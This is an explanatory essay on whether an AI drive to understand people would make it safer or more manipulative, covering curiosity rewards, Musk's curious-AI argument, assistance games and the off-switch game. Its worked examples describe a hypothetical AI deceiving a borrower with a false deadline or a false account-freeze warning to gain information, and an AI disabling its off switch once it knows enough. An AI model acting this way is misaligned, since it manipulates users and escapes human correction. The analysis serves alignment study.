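# A Drive to Understand Humans as an Alignment Target, and Its Manipulation Risks

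## What it means for an AI to want to understand people

Some researchers and developers propose giving AI systems a drive to understand people, meaning a lasting motivation to work out what they think, feel and value. Supporters expect such a system to be safe, either because it would take an interest in people and so protect them, or because it would serve them better once it knew what they needed. Critics reply that a system skilled at working out what people think is also well placed to manipulate them, which roughly means influencing them in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement (philosophers dispute the exact definition). Whether an AI that wants to understand people would be safer or better at manipulating them depends largely on what "wants to understand" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different designs.

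### Basic terms

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that behave in accordance with human values. An alignment target is a goal, value or disposition that developers try to give a system. Candidates include honesty, obedience to the user and a wish to understand people.

A drive is a standing motivation that shapes what a system seeks, which is different from what the system can do. A chess program, for example, can play losing moves without having any drive to lose. Saying that a system has a drive doesn't imply that it has feelings. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, ascribes agency to a system to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. A system could meet that standard without any inner experience.

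Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want and feel, and to predict what they will do. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) traces the term to a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have it.

A human model is any representation a system has of how people think, judge or behave. A user model is a human model of one user. It can be an explicit profile, with entries such as income or age, or an unlabelled pattern in a neural network's internal activity. Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, contrasts the usual kind of profile, which links behaviour to preferences by correlation, with a model that keeps several explicit guesses about a person's mental state and revises them. Gena's example is a care robot whose elderly user hesitates and does not mention the day's medication. The user may believe they have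 already taken it, have forgotten it, or be avoiding the subject, so it is better for the robot to ask than to record "low adherence".

Some user models also predict the effect of the system's behaviour. The model in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) includes p(s<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t−1</sub>, a<sub>t−1</sub>), the probability that the user will be in state s at turn t, given the user's previous state and the system's last action a. A system that estimates this probability well can predict how its words will affect the user.

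### Where a language model's picture of people comes from

Developers train the large language models behind chatbots in stages, starting with a very large body of text and adjusting the model until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Anthropic, for instance, reports that it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and diverse datasets before further training. Much human writing records people explaining themselves, arguing and misreading one another, so learning how beliefs and wishes lead to words would help a model predict it. Nguyen's survey supports this with experiments in which researchers recovered story characters' beliefs from a model's internal activity.

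Developers then reward the model for good answers. Human raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Because rating every answer by hand would cost too much, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices and score answers in their place. Only the difference between two scores matters, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so the raters don't have to agree on an absolute scale. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores on average. When a reference answer exists, as in much of mathematics, a simple program can do the scoring instead. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) contrasts this method with learning from human preferences. The method doesn't work for advice to a worried person, because there is no reference answer to check the advice against.

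The reward model is a model of humans, since its only function is to predict their approval. It scores only the answer, so two systems that give the same answers for different reasons get the same reward. Ward adds that a system trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal. Both points make it hard to know which drive, if any, training has produced.

### Three proposals that share a name

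One proposal is to make understanding people a final goal, which the AI pursues for its own sake. The best-known similar idea is Elon Musk's plan for a maximally curious AI. Such a system would keep investigating a person after it had learned everything it needed to help, and it would care about people's wellbeing only to the extent that it made them more informative. This could lead to bad outcomes. *Taking the AI’s Perspective* argues that a system whose goal is to find simple explanations for its observations could satisfy that goal thousands or millions of times faster without living humans than by talking with them. A drive to understand people specifically would at least require people, or records or simulations of them, to study.

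Developers also cannot be sure of instilling the drive they intend. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* describes a hypothetical in which Musk rewards an AI for every act that seems curious and punishes it for every incurious one. The resulting AI passes all its curiosity tests, but it may have learned to want knowledge of the position of every atom in the solar system, weighted by how interesting humans would find it.

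Other researchers want an AI to understand people as a means of helping them. The system's final goal is the person's good, or whatever the person prefers, and it looks for information because it cannot help without it. Assistance games, in which a machine serves a person whose preferences it must learn, express this idea mathematically. Such a system can be expected to ask questions while an answer could still change what it does, and then stop.

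*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) aims to train assistants to understand their users. Good help often depends on things a user has not said, which ordinary chat logs do not record. The researchers therefore simulate users and keep a written record of each one's goals, concerns and mood at every turn. A teacher model uses this hidden record to write a well-informed reply, and the assistant learns to give that reply from the visible conversation alone. Across three model families, the training raised scores for following a user's preferences by 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points. Two models also improved on every theory-of-mind test, but the third, OLMo, improved on one benchmark and declined on another, even though it had become better at following preferences. Because the method trains assistants to produce particular replies, higher scores do not establish that they have acquired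 any drive to learn about people.

Much of the literature on AI and theory of mind treats understanding as an ability rather than as either of these motives. A system can use that ability for whatever its other goals, its training or its operator favour. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* observes that pretraining on human text plausibly gives models human-like representations, and that they need to grasp concepts such as helpfulness and harmlessness very early. A model can grasp these concepts without acting on them. Knowing only that a system can understand people is not enough to predict whether it would ask a user anything, or what it would do with the reply.

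In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that a user model can shape behaviour without any drive to understand people. They compressed the guesses that three small open-weight language models made about their users into 128 numbers, which they could edit and write back into the model. In one example, lowering the inferred income from middle to low shifted the model's travel suggestions toward cheaper options. Changing the inferred intent altered whether a model refused the same harmful request. On Llama-3.1-8B, edits changed the targeted guess 78% of the time, against 13% for random edits of the same size, but they also disturbed guesses about other attributes 37% of the time. These edits changed the model's beliefs about the user, which may be false.

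*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* disputes the sharp line between ability and motive. It proposes that an AI that can simulate what people prefer already has most of the machinery for an intrinsic drive to fulfil those preferences, so progress in capability would also bring some progress in alignment. The argument starts from the human experience that pleasing a total stranger often feels good in itself. Whether this carries over to language models is an open empirical question, and an AI with most of the machinery would still lack the part that directs it toward fulfilling preferences.

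### A user who asks about a loan

Suppose a person writes to an AI assistant late in the evening. They owe money on several credit cards and have been sleeping badly. A lender has offered them a loan that would pay off the cards, and they ask the assistant whether to take it.

Asking AI for financial advice is common. A Gallup poll of 5,075 adults, covered in Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026), found that about one in five Americans who sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI. In WSOC-TV's *People worried about money seem to be turning to AI for advice* (2026), an adviser from a nonprofit debt counselling service says people struggling with debt are doing the same, and worries about how much of their finances they hand over.

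The assistant could infer much more than the user states. Nguyen's survey cites work in which language models inferred an author's education and socioeconomic status from text, even after anonymisation. The user's wording might suggest how well they understand interest, whether they have already decided and want reassurance, and how readily they would accept the first offer that promised relief. Many of these guesses would be uncertain. For example, a user who never says how much they owe may be ashamed, may not know, or may think it irrelevant.

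An assistant can also do harm by ignoring a user's circumstances, because standard advice may be wrong for that person. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions on health and money, including whether to pay off debt or invest. A language model scored the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first without knowing who had asked and then with a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the model saw the profile. Adding up to five personal facts to the question, such as income, debts and savings, raised it to almost 4. The researchers did not validate the model's scores against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but scores fell for all three systems and in both subjects.

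How the assistant uses its inferences depends on which of the three designs it follows. If understanding people is its final goal, it might ask how the debts began, what the user worries about at night and what their family knows. It would keep asking after it had answered the loan question. It would not value the user's solvency for its own sake, and it might learn more from a borrower in crisis than from one who has paid off their credit cards.

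An assistant that wants to understand the user in order to help would ask about the interest rate, the fees and the user's income, because each could change its advice. It might bring up the user's poor sleep to suggest waiting until morning to sign anything. If the user didn't want to discuss their health, the assistant would have little reason to press.

If an assistant has only the ability to understand people, its conduct depends on who deploys it and what they reward. A debt charity that trained it on how clients fared could end up with an assistant that looks just like the helper. A lender that rewarded signed contracts could end up with one that used the same signs of exhaustion and worry to time its offer. If developers rewarded high user ratings, the assistant might tell this user that the loan sounds like a sensible fresh start.

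Counting questions would not reliably distinguish these assistants. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats curiosity as a risk factor, and one of its two measures is how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. By that measure, an assistant that asks for the interest rate looks riskier than one that guesses. The other measure is closer to the difference that matters here, because it makes the model choose between exploring unknown content and avoiding a safety-relevant downside. With the borrower, the revealing test is whether an assistant keeps probing when doing so would burden them and could not improve the advice.

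### What theory of mind offers alignment, and what it risks

In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) describes what alignment might gain and lose from systems that can infer people's mental states, drawing largely on research on human theory of mind. The main benefit for an individual user is that the system can infer goals they have not stated. Someone who types "Help me file my tax return" may want an adviser, a completed form or a lesson in how taxes work, and a system that can tell which they want will do better than one that takes the request literally. Our borrower may likewise be asking for a calculation, a way to stop worrying, or permission.

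Street also expects such a system to explain things better. It could match the difficulty of an answer to what the user seems to know, leave out what they already understand, and soften its tone when they are distressed. In a group, it could help people with conflicting aims reach agreement, or judge how a decision would affect each of them.

An AI that tries to infer what people want may get it wrong. Street imagines an assistant that takes complaints about a boss as an instruction to send a resignation email, or a longing for an expensive car as an order to buy it. Accurate inference has risks too, because a system that can predict how its words will change someone's beliefs can also deceive them, and may do so to profit a developer or a scammer. Tailoring answers can also make them worse for some people. Street cites evidence that language models gave less accurate answers to users who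 seemed less able to check them.

An assistant that responds with empathy may lead people to disclose more than is wise, rely on it emotionally and draw on fewer other sources, which leaves them more exposed to misinformation and manipulation. A system that predicts reactions well can also please users now in ways that conflict with what they want later. Street gives the example of a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for their community but prefers answers that never challenge their political biases. Training on human approval may reinforce a system's tendency to please users in this way.

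In 2024, Street called for research into whether language models already adapt their answers to what they infer about a user's inner states. Holmov and colleagues have since partly answered this question, at least for inferred intent in small models. Ward calls a greater theory of mind "dual-use" because it makes a system better able to satisfy people's goals, but manipulation and deception also require it.

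## Curiosity about people as a goal in itself

Elon Musk has argued since 2023, when he launched the AI company xAI, that a maximally curious AI would be the safest kind. As Shin reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (2023), he said that to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were probably more interesting than the other planets, the moons and the asteroids put together. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

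1. A curious AI seeks out what is interesting.
2. Humanity is more interesting than its absence.
3. So a curious AI will preserve humanity.

Musk wants this AI to try to understand the whole universe, including people as an especially interesting part. A drive to understand people specifically would make the second premise easier to defend, because studying asteroids could not satisfy that drive. The other steps are about equally doubtful in both versions of the argument.

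Musk prefers curiosity to a moral code partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to program. He also worries that an AI trained to be good could flip into the opposite, known as the Waluigi effect after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's games. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, sees little evidence for the effect. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Nazis, for example, and Alexander has never seen that training make it praise Hitler. If the effect were real, curiosity would be no safer, because an AI trained to be curious could flip into one that preferred boring moon dust to cities.

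Musk gave a fuller version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026. He said that an AI can understand the universe only if it exists and is curious, so it would want intelligence to survive and spread. He added that it would want to find out where humanity is heading, which requires humanity to continue. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that Nazi and Soviet physicists sought the truth about physics, and nobody would want them to keep gaining power for that reason. Musk replied that they were stuck in systems they could not escape, and that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties.

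His later statements keep the argument but add other goals. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he predicted that a curious, truth-seeking AI would "foster humanity", but also wanted developers to make sure it cares about people and wants them to be happy. In October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would support humanity to see how it develops, according to the Chinese version in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*. In his newest interview, published by Tablet magazine on 1 December, he suggested that AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, according to the summary in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). That goal would protect people's freedom whether or not an AI found them interesting.

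### Three ways to reward curiosity

The first premise depends on what "interesting" means. To train a curious system, a developer has to choose a quantity that a program can calculate and use it as an intrinsic reward, which is a reward for learning or novelty itself rather than for an outside result such as winning a game. Researchers have tried several such quantities, and they would lead a system to treat a person in quite different ways.

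The simplest is prediction error. The system predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

r<sub>t</sub> = ‖ŝ<sub>t+1</sub> − s<sub>t+1</sub>‖²

Here ŝ<sub>t+1</sub> is the prediction and s<sub>t+1</sub> is what actually happens. A system with this reward looks for surprises. In a conversation, it would steer toward subjects where it could not predict the person's replies, and drop each one as the replies became predictable.

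But some things never become predictable. A robot exploring a maze might find a television showing random static. It can't predict the next frame however long it watches, so it keeps earning a high reward and has no reason to leave. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent then took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze. A person whose speech had become random, perhaps through delirium, could hold a system's attention in the same way, and this reward alone would give the system no reason to want the person to recover.

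*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) describes a way to keep agents from wasting attention on irrelevant surprises. The agent predicts only those features of its surroundings that help it work out which action it just took. It can therefore ignore leaves moving in the wind, because its actions don't affect them. It can still get stuck on a television if it holds the remote control, because its actions change what is on the screen. If the agent were studying a person, the same method would direct its attention to whatever it could influence in them.

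Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. A simple version of this reward, called learning progress, is:

r<sub>t</sub> = E(θ<sub>t−1</sub>, D<sub>t</sub>) − E(θ<sub>t</sub>, D<sub>t</sub>)

E(θ, D) is the error that a model with settings θ makes on the data D. The formula compares the model's error before and after it learns from the latest observations, using the same observations both times. The robot would get no reward for watching static, because studying it does not improve the predictions, so it would walk away from the television. Studying a new acquaintance would bring a large reward at first and then less and less.

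A third option is information gain, which Houthooft and colleagues (2016) used in *VIME*:

r<sub>t</sub> = D<sub>KL</sub>[ p(θ | h<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>) ‖ p(θ | h<sub>t</sub>) ]

In this formula, θ stands for the unknown facts about how the world or a person works. The system starts with beliefs about θ based on its history h<sub>t</sub>, takes an action a<sub>t</sub>, sees the result s<sub>t+1</sub> and updates its beliefs. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the beliefs have changed. Static again gives no reward once the system is sure that it is static. With a person, the system would choose the action that best distinguished between its competing theories about them.

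That action could be harmful. Suppose a system is talking to the borrower from the previous section, who is deciding whether to take a loan to pay off credit cards. The system assigns equal probability to the borrower giving in to time pressure and resisting it. It could ask, but people often misjudge how they would behave. If 60% of those who give in would say so, and 40% of those who resist would wrongly say the same, the expected information gain from asking is about 0.03 bits, where one bit would remove all the uncertainty. The system could instead falsely announce that the offer ends at midnight. If 90% of those who give in would then sign, and 10% of those who resist, the expected gain is about 0.53 bits, or 18 times as much, because the formula has no term for harm to the borrower.

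### Why watching gives way to experimenting

Learning progress looks like the best candidate for Musk's purposes, because it rewards understanding and doesn't reward noise. But it also has a problem, which the table illustrates with invented numbers for a system's error about the borrower before and after it learns from each stage of their acquaintance.

| What the system observes | Error before learning | Error after learning | Reward |
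|---|---|---|---|
| First conversations | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Later conversations | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Further conversations | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| A crisis that the system provokes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

By the third stage the system has learned most of what it can learn by watching, and it receives almost no reward. It then falsely tells the borrower that their bank is about to freeze their account. The borrower panics and behaves in ways the system has never seen, so its error jumps to 0.8. As it learns how they act in a panic, the error falls to 0.5. The reward is this drop of 0.3, which is 30 times the reward for the last quiet stage. The new behaviour soon becomes familiar too, and the system has to cause another disturbance to get another large reward.

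Even a system that cared only about the truth would have reasons to interfere. Watching can't show how the borrower would act in circumstances that never arise, and it often leaves cause and effect unclear. The debts may be causing the poor sleep, or the poor sleep may be leading to bad decisions about money. Scientists run experiments to answer such questions, so truth-seeking, which Musk usually mentions together with curiosity, makes experiments on people more attractive.

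With a steady supply of strangers, the system might move on to someone new instead of provoking a crisis, since a complete stranger would yield a reward of 0.5. But people resemble one another, and after thousands of conversations the system would start each new one with a good general model of people. If its error about a stranger began at 0.4, the first conversations would yield only 0.05, and provoking a crisis would again be the better option.

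A developer could also change the reward. The formula above does not penalize the system for the jump in error when the crisis begins. If it simply subtracted each error from the one before, the rise from 0.34 to 0.8 would reduce the reward by 0.46 and the fall to 0.5 would add 0.3, so provoking the crisis would leave the system 0.16 worse off. The total reward over the acquaintance would equal the first error minus the last, however many crises happened in between. The system would then do best by ending up with a borrower it could predict almost perfectly. It could achieve this by studying the borrower honestly or by encouraging the borrower to lead a narrow and repetitive life.

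The example shows only that a system can follow a sensible definition of curiosity exactly and still gain by upsetting the person it studies. It doesn't describe how today's chatbots behave, because developers train them mainly on other rewards.

### Whether the drive would take hold and last

Musk's first premise also assumes that developers can give an AI the right kind of curiosity, which Alexander doubts. Besides the AI that learns to want to know the position of every atom, he imagines one that is curious only about things that already exist. It might later forbid people to have children, because they would complicate the world it was trying to understand. Another AI might measure interest by mathematical complexity, on which random noise can score higher than humans. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity can be satisfied better by something dull than by people,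 just as static satisfies a definition based on prediction error.

He adds that a maximally curious AI would give developers less practice in correcting such mistakes. Companies can sell a system that follows instructions, use it for office work, and find out where it goes wrong before they build anything more powerful. It is less clear what office work a maximally curious system would do.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares question whether a very capable AI would have a drive like this at all. They distinguish the useful work that curiosity does from the enjoyment that makes humans do it. A machine could do the same work by estimating how much a discovery would help it reach its goals. It could also notice that looking into odd things for no obvious reason has often proved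 useful, and set aside some time for that. In their view, wanting knowledge for its own sake would add nothing, just as a driver would gain nothing from a drug that made opening car doors delightful.

An AI that studied people only as a means to some other goal would also lose interest in them once they had nothing more to teach it that served the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one over and over until the end of time. Whether this loss of interest would be good for people depends on the AI's goal.

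Musk can accept much of this, because he wants developers to install curiosity and does not expect it to appear by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI might replace even a built-in curiosity drive with a more efficient calculation. However, they also argue that an AI that wanted only to make titanium cubes would refuse to turn itself into a happier AI, because it would foresee fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI whose only final goal was to understand people would refuse to give up that goal. A curiosity drive seems more likely to disappear from a system in which it is a minor habit among stronger goals. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, but they expect the result to look very different from human curiosity.

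### More interesting than what?

The second premise compares a world with humans to one without them, which Musk usually illustrates with rocks. Patel questioned this comparison, saying that people may be more interesting than rocks, but an AI could turn people into something more interesting still. Alexander similarly asks whether an AI that had already studied humans for a thousand years would find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

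Musk replied to Patel that variety matters as well as quantity. If an AI destroyed humanity, he argued, it would gain only enough material to slightly increase the number of robots, and it would never find out how humanity might have developed. This is reasonable for an AI with the resources of many star systems, which could keep one inhabited planet using a tiny share of them. The argument is weaker for an earlier period, when AI systems and people might compete for the same land and electricity. An AI that kept people for this reason would also have a reason to keep only as many as it needed to go on learning.

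The protection is even weaker for any one person. In the Tablet interview, Musk compared many people to scripted video game characters (Wilkins, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees*). He said they were definitely human, but that their "dialogue tree is quite limited". A curious AI that agreed with him could learn most of what there is to know about such people from a small sample.

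Musk has also speculated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that our world may be a simulation, and that whoever runs it will switch it off if it gets boring. If a curious AI treated humanity the same way, people would be safe only as long as they stayed interesting.

### What an interested AI would preserve

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an AI can find people interesting without wanting them to live well. Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely fare well as a result. An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and prod them to see what happens. It might dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles, and run simulations from then on. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, but Alexander notes that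 once they had seen the result, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

Shin raises the same worry with the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer wipes out humanity but stays interested in five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

Even Musk's hopeful comparisons describe survival and comfort without freedom. When Patel observed that humans, for all their curiosity, do not try to expand the territory of chimpanzees, Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have created protected zones for them instead. The chimpanzees have no say in where the boundaries run. In the Economist interview, Zanny Minton Beddoes reminded Musk of his earlier remark that people might at best become the AI's pet Labradors, and he replied that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures". They may be, but their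 owners decide where they live and whether they breed.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that people would have a good future only if an AI cared about them in exactly the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI with one drive a little like curiosity and another a little like the wish to conserve nature. Observers might find both drives encouraging, but the AI might preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself, just as humans who love nature might still edit out parasites and malarial mosquitoes if they could.

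An AI that cared about freedom could also go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares describe several things that "free people getting what they want" could mean to an AI. It might grant every wish, until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might prevent this by keeping people apart. It might let humanity change over time but steer the changes toward its own odd tastes. These cases are relevant to Musk's newest suggestion because an AI could maximise humanity's total freedom of action in ways that many people would hate. Yudkowsky and Soares offer them as illustrations, not forecasts. They think it is possible in principle to build an AI that does what people mean, but they don't think current training methods can do it.

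If an AI with curiosity as its basic goal went wrong, people might have no way to intervene. Alexander compares two AIs that both end up dissecting people. The one that was ordered to be curious stops when its developer tells it to, while the one with curiosity as its basic goal carries on. He would therefore first build an AI that follows orders, and decide later whether to order it to be curious.

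### What the best replies repair

Defenders of curiosity can reply that it doesn't have to be an AI's only motive. Alexander himself calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it is not the whole alignment strategy. Musk wants an AI that also cares about people's happiness. That second motive would give the AI some reason not to harm the people it studies, which curiosity alone doesn't provide.

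The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that curiosity would then compete with human welfare. Suppose the system in the earlier example gives equal weight to its learning and to the borrower's welfare. The learning reward is 0.29 higher for the crisis than for another quiet conversation, so the system will provoke the crisis whenever it estimates the harm to the borrower at less than 0.29 on the same scale. If welfare gets nine times the weight of learning, the threshold falls to about 0.03. The system will then cause fewer and milder crises, but it will still cause some, and it will rely on its own estimate of the harm. In this design, only the weight on welfare protects people, including from the system's own curiosity. Developers could forbid experiments on people outright, but they would have to define an experiment, which is hard because every question a system asks has some effect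 on the person who answers it.

Another reply is that an AI could take an interest in people as they are when undisturbed, much as a field biologist wants to see how animals behave in the wild. A developer could try to build this into the reward by rewarding the system only for learning about behaviour that would have happened without it. The system would then receive neither the 0.3 for the crisis, which it caused, nor the gain from the false deadline.

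This repair handles provocation better than the others, but it has problems of its own. The system needs a reliable estimate of what people would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. That estimate would be very doubtful for a system that talks to hundreds of millions of people and has already changed how they live. People also behave differently when they know they are being watched, so the system would learn most by watching in secret. And a system that avoids disturbing people has no reason to help them, even to warn the borrower who is about to sign a ruinous contract, because the warning would change the behavior it is trying to observe.

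A third reply, made on AI forums, is that a system that seeks learning will favour living complexity. It can learn only a limited amount from a dead planet and nothing from random noise, but a living civilisation keeps producing new ideas, languages and institutions. Schmidhuber similarly argues that advanced AIs would be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, at least as long as they did not fully understand it. This argument improves on Musk's comparison with rocks because it explains why people might stay interesting for a long time. It also answers Alexander's worry about random noise, provided developers reward learning progress or information gain rather than prediction error.

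This argument is a weaker answer to Alexander's suggestion that an AI could dissect a few thousand people and then rely on simulations. A simulation would have to be very detailed to produce everything a real civilisation would invent, but an AI that wanted only general principles could use a cruder one. Other forms of life could also supply complexity, including forms the AI designed itself.

The argument from living complexity supports freedom more strongly than comfort. People who can choose how to live will probably produce more novelty than people kept in tanks, so an AI that wanted novelty would have some reason to leave them free. It would have much less reason to keep them safe or content, since wars and famines also make people do new things.

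## Understanding people in order to help them

An AI whose goal was to serve people would have a reason from the start to keep them safe, while one that only found them interesting would have little reason to do so. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have expressed the goal of serving people mathematically, which makes it possible to work out when such an AI would ask a question and when it would stop.

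### A goal that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known version of the model, now usually called an assistance game. In earlier methods, a robot watched someone, inferred their goal and adopted it, so a robot that watched people make their morning coffee would learn to want coffee for itself. These methods also made the person a poor teacher, because someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot never asks what the buttons do.

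In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same surroundings and share one reward:

R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a<sup>H</sup> and a<sup>R</sup> are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The game goes like this:

1. Chance sets θ and the starting state. The human knows θ. The robot knows only how likely each possible value is.
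2. Both players see the state of the world and choose an action.
3. The human gets a reward that depends on θ, and the robot's score is the same number.
4. The robot sees what the human did and updates its beliefs about θ. The world changes, and the players return to step 2.

The robot learns about θ because a better estimate helps it increase the human's reward, even though the reward has no term for learning. The human has the same reason to teach the robot.

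Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if the person makes two staples, the robot will conclude that they much prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If they make one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does best by making one of each, which gives up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. To interpret that choice correctly, the robot has to know that the person may be teaching it and not just making what they like best.

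### When it pays to ask

The value of a question depends on how likely the answer is to change a decision. Take the borrower who is considering a loan to pay off credit cards. The assistant thinks that option A, turning the loan down, is right for them with probability p. A right choice is worth 10 to the borrower and a wrong one costs them 10. Answering a question costs them 1 in time and effort, and for now we can assume that their answer settles the matter. Asking is therefore always worth 10 − 1 = 9. Recommending A without asking is worth, on average:

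10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

At p = 0.6, acting without asking yields 2, so the assistant should ask. At p = 0.97, it yields 9.4, and asking would waste the borrower's time. Asking and acting without asking have equal value at p = 0.95, so the assistant stops asking above that point.

A system with curiosity as its final goal has no such stopping point. At p = 0.97, the borrower's answer would still provide about 0.19 bits of information, and a system rewarded for information would still seek it. A developer could penalize the system for each question, but the system would then stop when the borrower became too predictable for another answer to outweigh the penalty, whether or not the borrower had the advice they needed.

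However, the helper's stopping point rises to 0.995 if either ten times as much is at stake or one answer settles ten similar future choices. An assistant that serves someone for years therefore has good reason to learn much more about them than one that answers a single question, and its interest could look a lot like curiosity. But unlike a curious assistant, the helper has to expect each question to improve some decision by enough to outweigh the burden on the person.

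The stopping point also depends on how much the assistant trusts the answer, so an assistant with a low opinion of someone's judgement will consult them less. If the borrower is right about their own interests only 80% of the time, asking can yield at most 5, and the assistant stops at p = 0.75.

### Why a helper would leave its off switch alone

The same reasoning applies to obedience. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off.

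Suppose the assistant could submit the loan application itself, and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that this would be right. Submitting it at once yields 2 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If it lets the borrower decide, a borrower who knows their own interests will allow a good application and block a bad one, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than submitting at once.

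Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. If U is the value of the plan to the human, the gain from waiting is:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The first term is the benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. In the loan example they are 6 and 4, so the gain is 4.

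This result depends on the robot being unsure what the human wants, and on the human being fairly good at choosing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. Giving the toddler an off switch would be reckless, because a toddler can't tell whether the car is driving badly.

The loan example shows how the two conditions interact if the borrower can make mistakes. If the borrower makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting yields 10(p − e). This is better than submitting the application at once only while 1 − p is greater than e, that is, while the assistant is more likely to be wrong than the borrower. If the borrower errs 10% of the time, the assistant stops deferring once p passes 0.9.

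Later work extends the result to humans who are not perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model limited human rationality in several ways, and again find that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

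This is a problem for a drive to understand people, because as the assistant learns more about the borrower, p moves closer to 1 and the assistant gains less by letting them decide. Developers can't fix this just by programming in more doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. They also point out that in their model the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot with another source, like an assistant with years of someone's messages, might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

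If the assistant's beliefs are accurate, it will override the borrower only when doing so leads to a better loan decision on average. But the borrower may also want to make their own decisions, even if they sometimes make bad ones. The assistant will respect that wish only if its model of what the borrower wants includes it.

### A wrong theory of how people err

To infer what people want from what they do, an assistant needs a theory of how wants lead to actions, including mistaken ones. A common theory, noisy rationality, is that people usually choose what is best for them and make random mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. Real mistakes often follow a pattern, so an assistant that assumes they are random can badly misjudge what people want.

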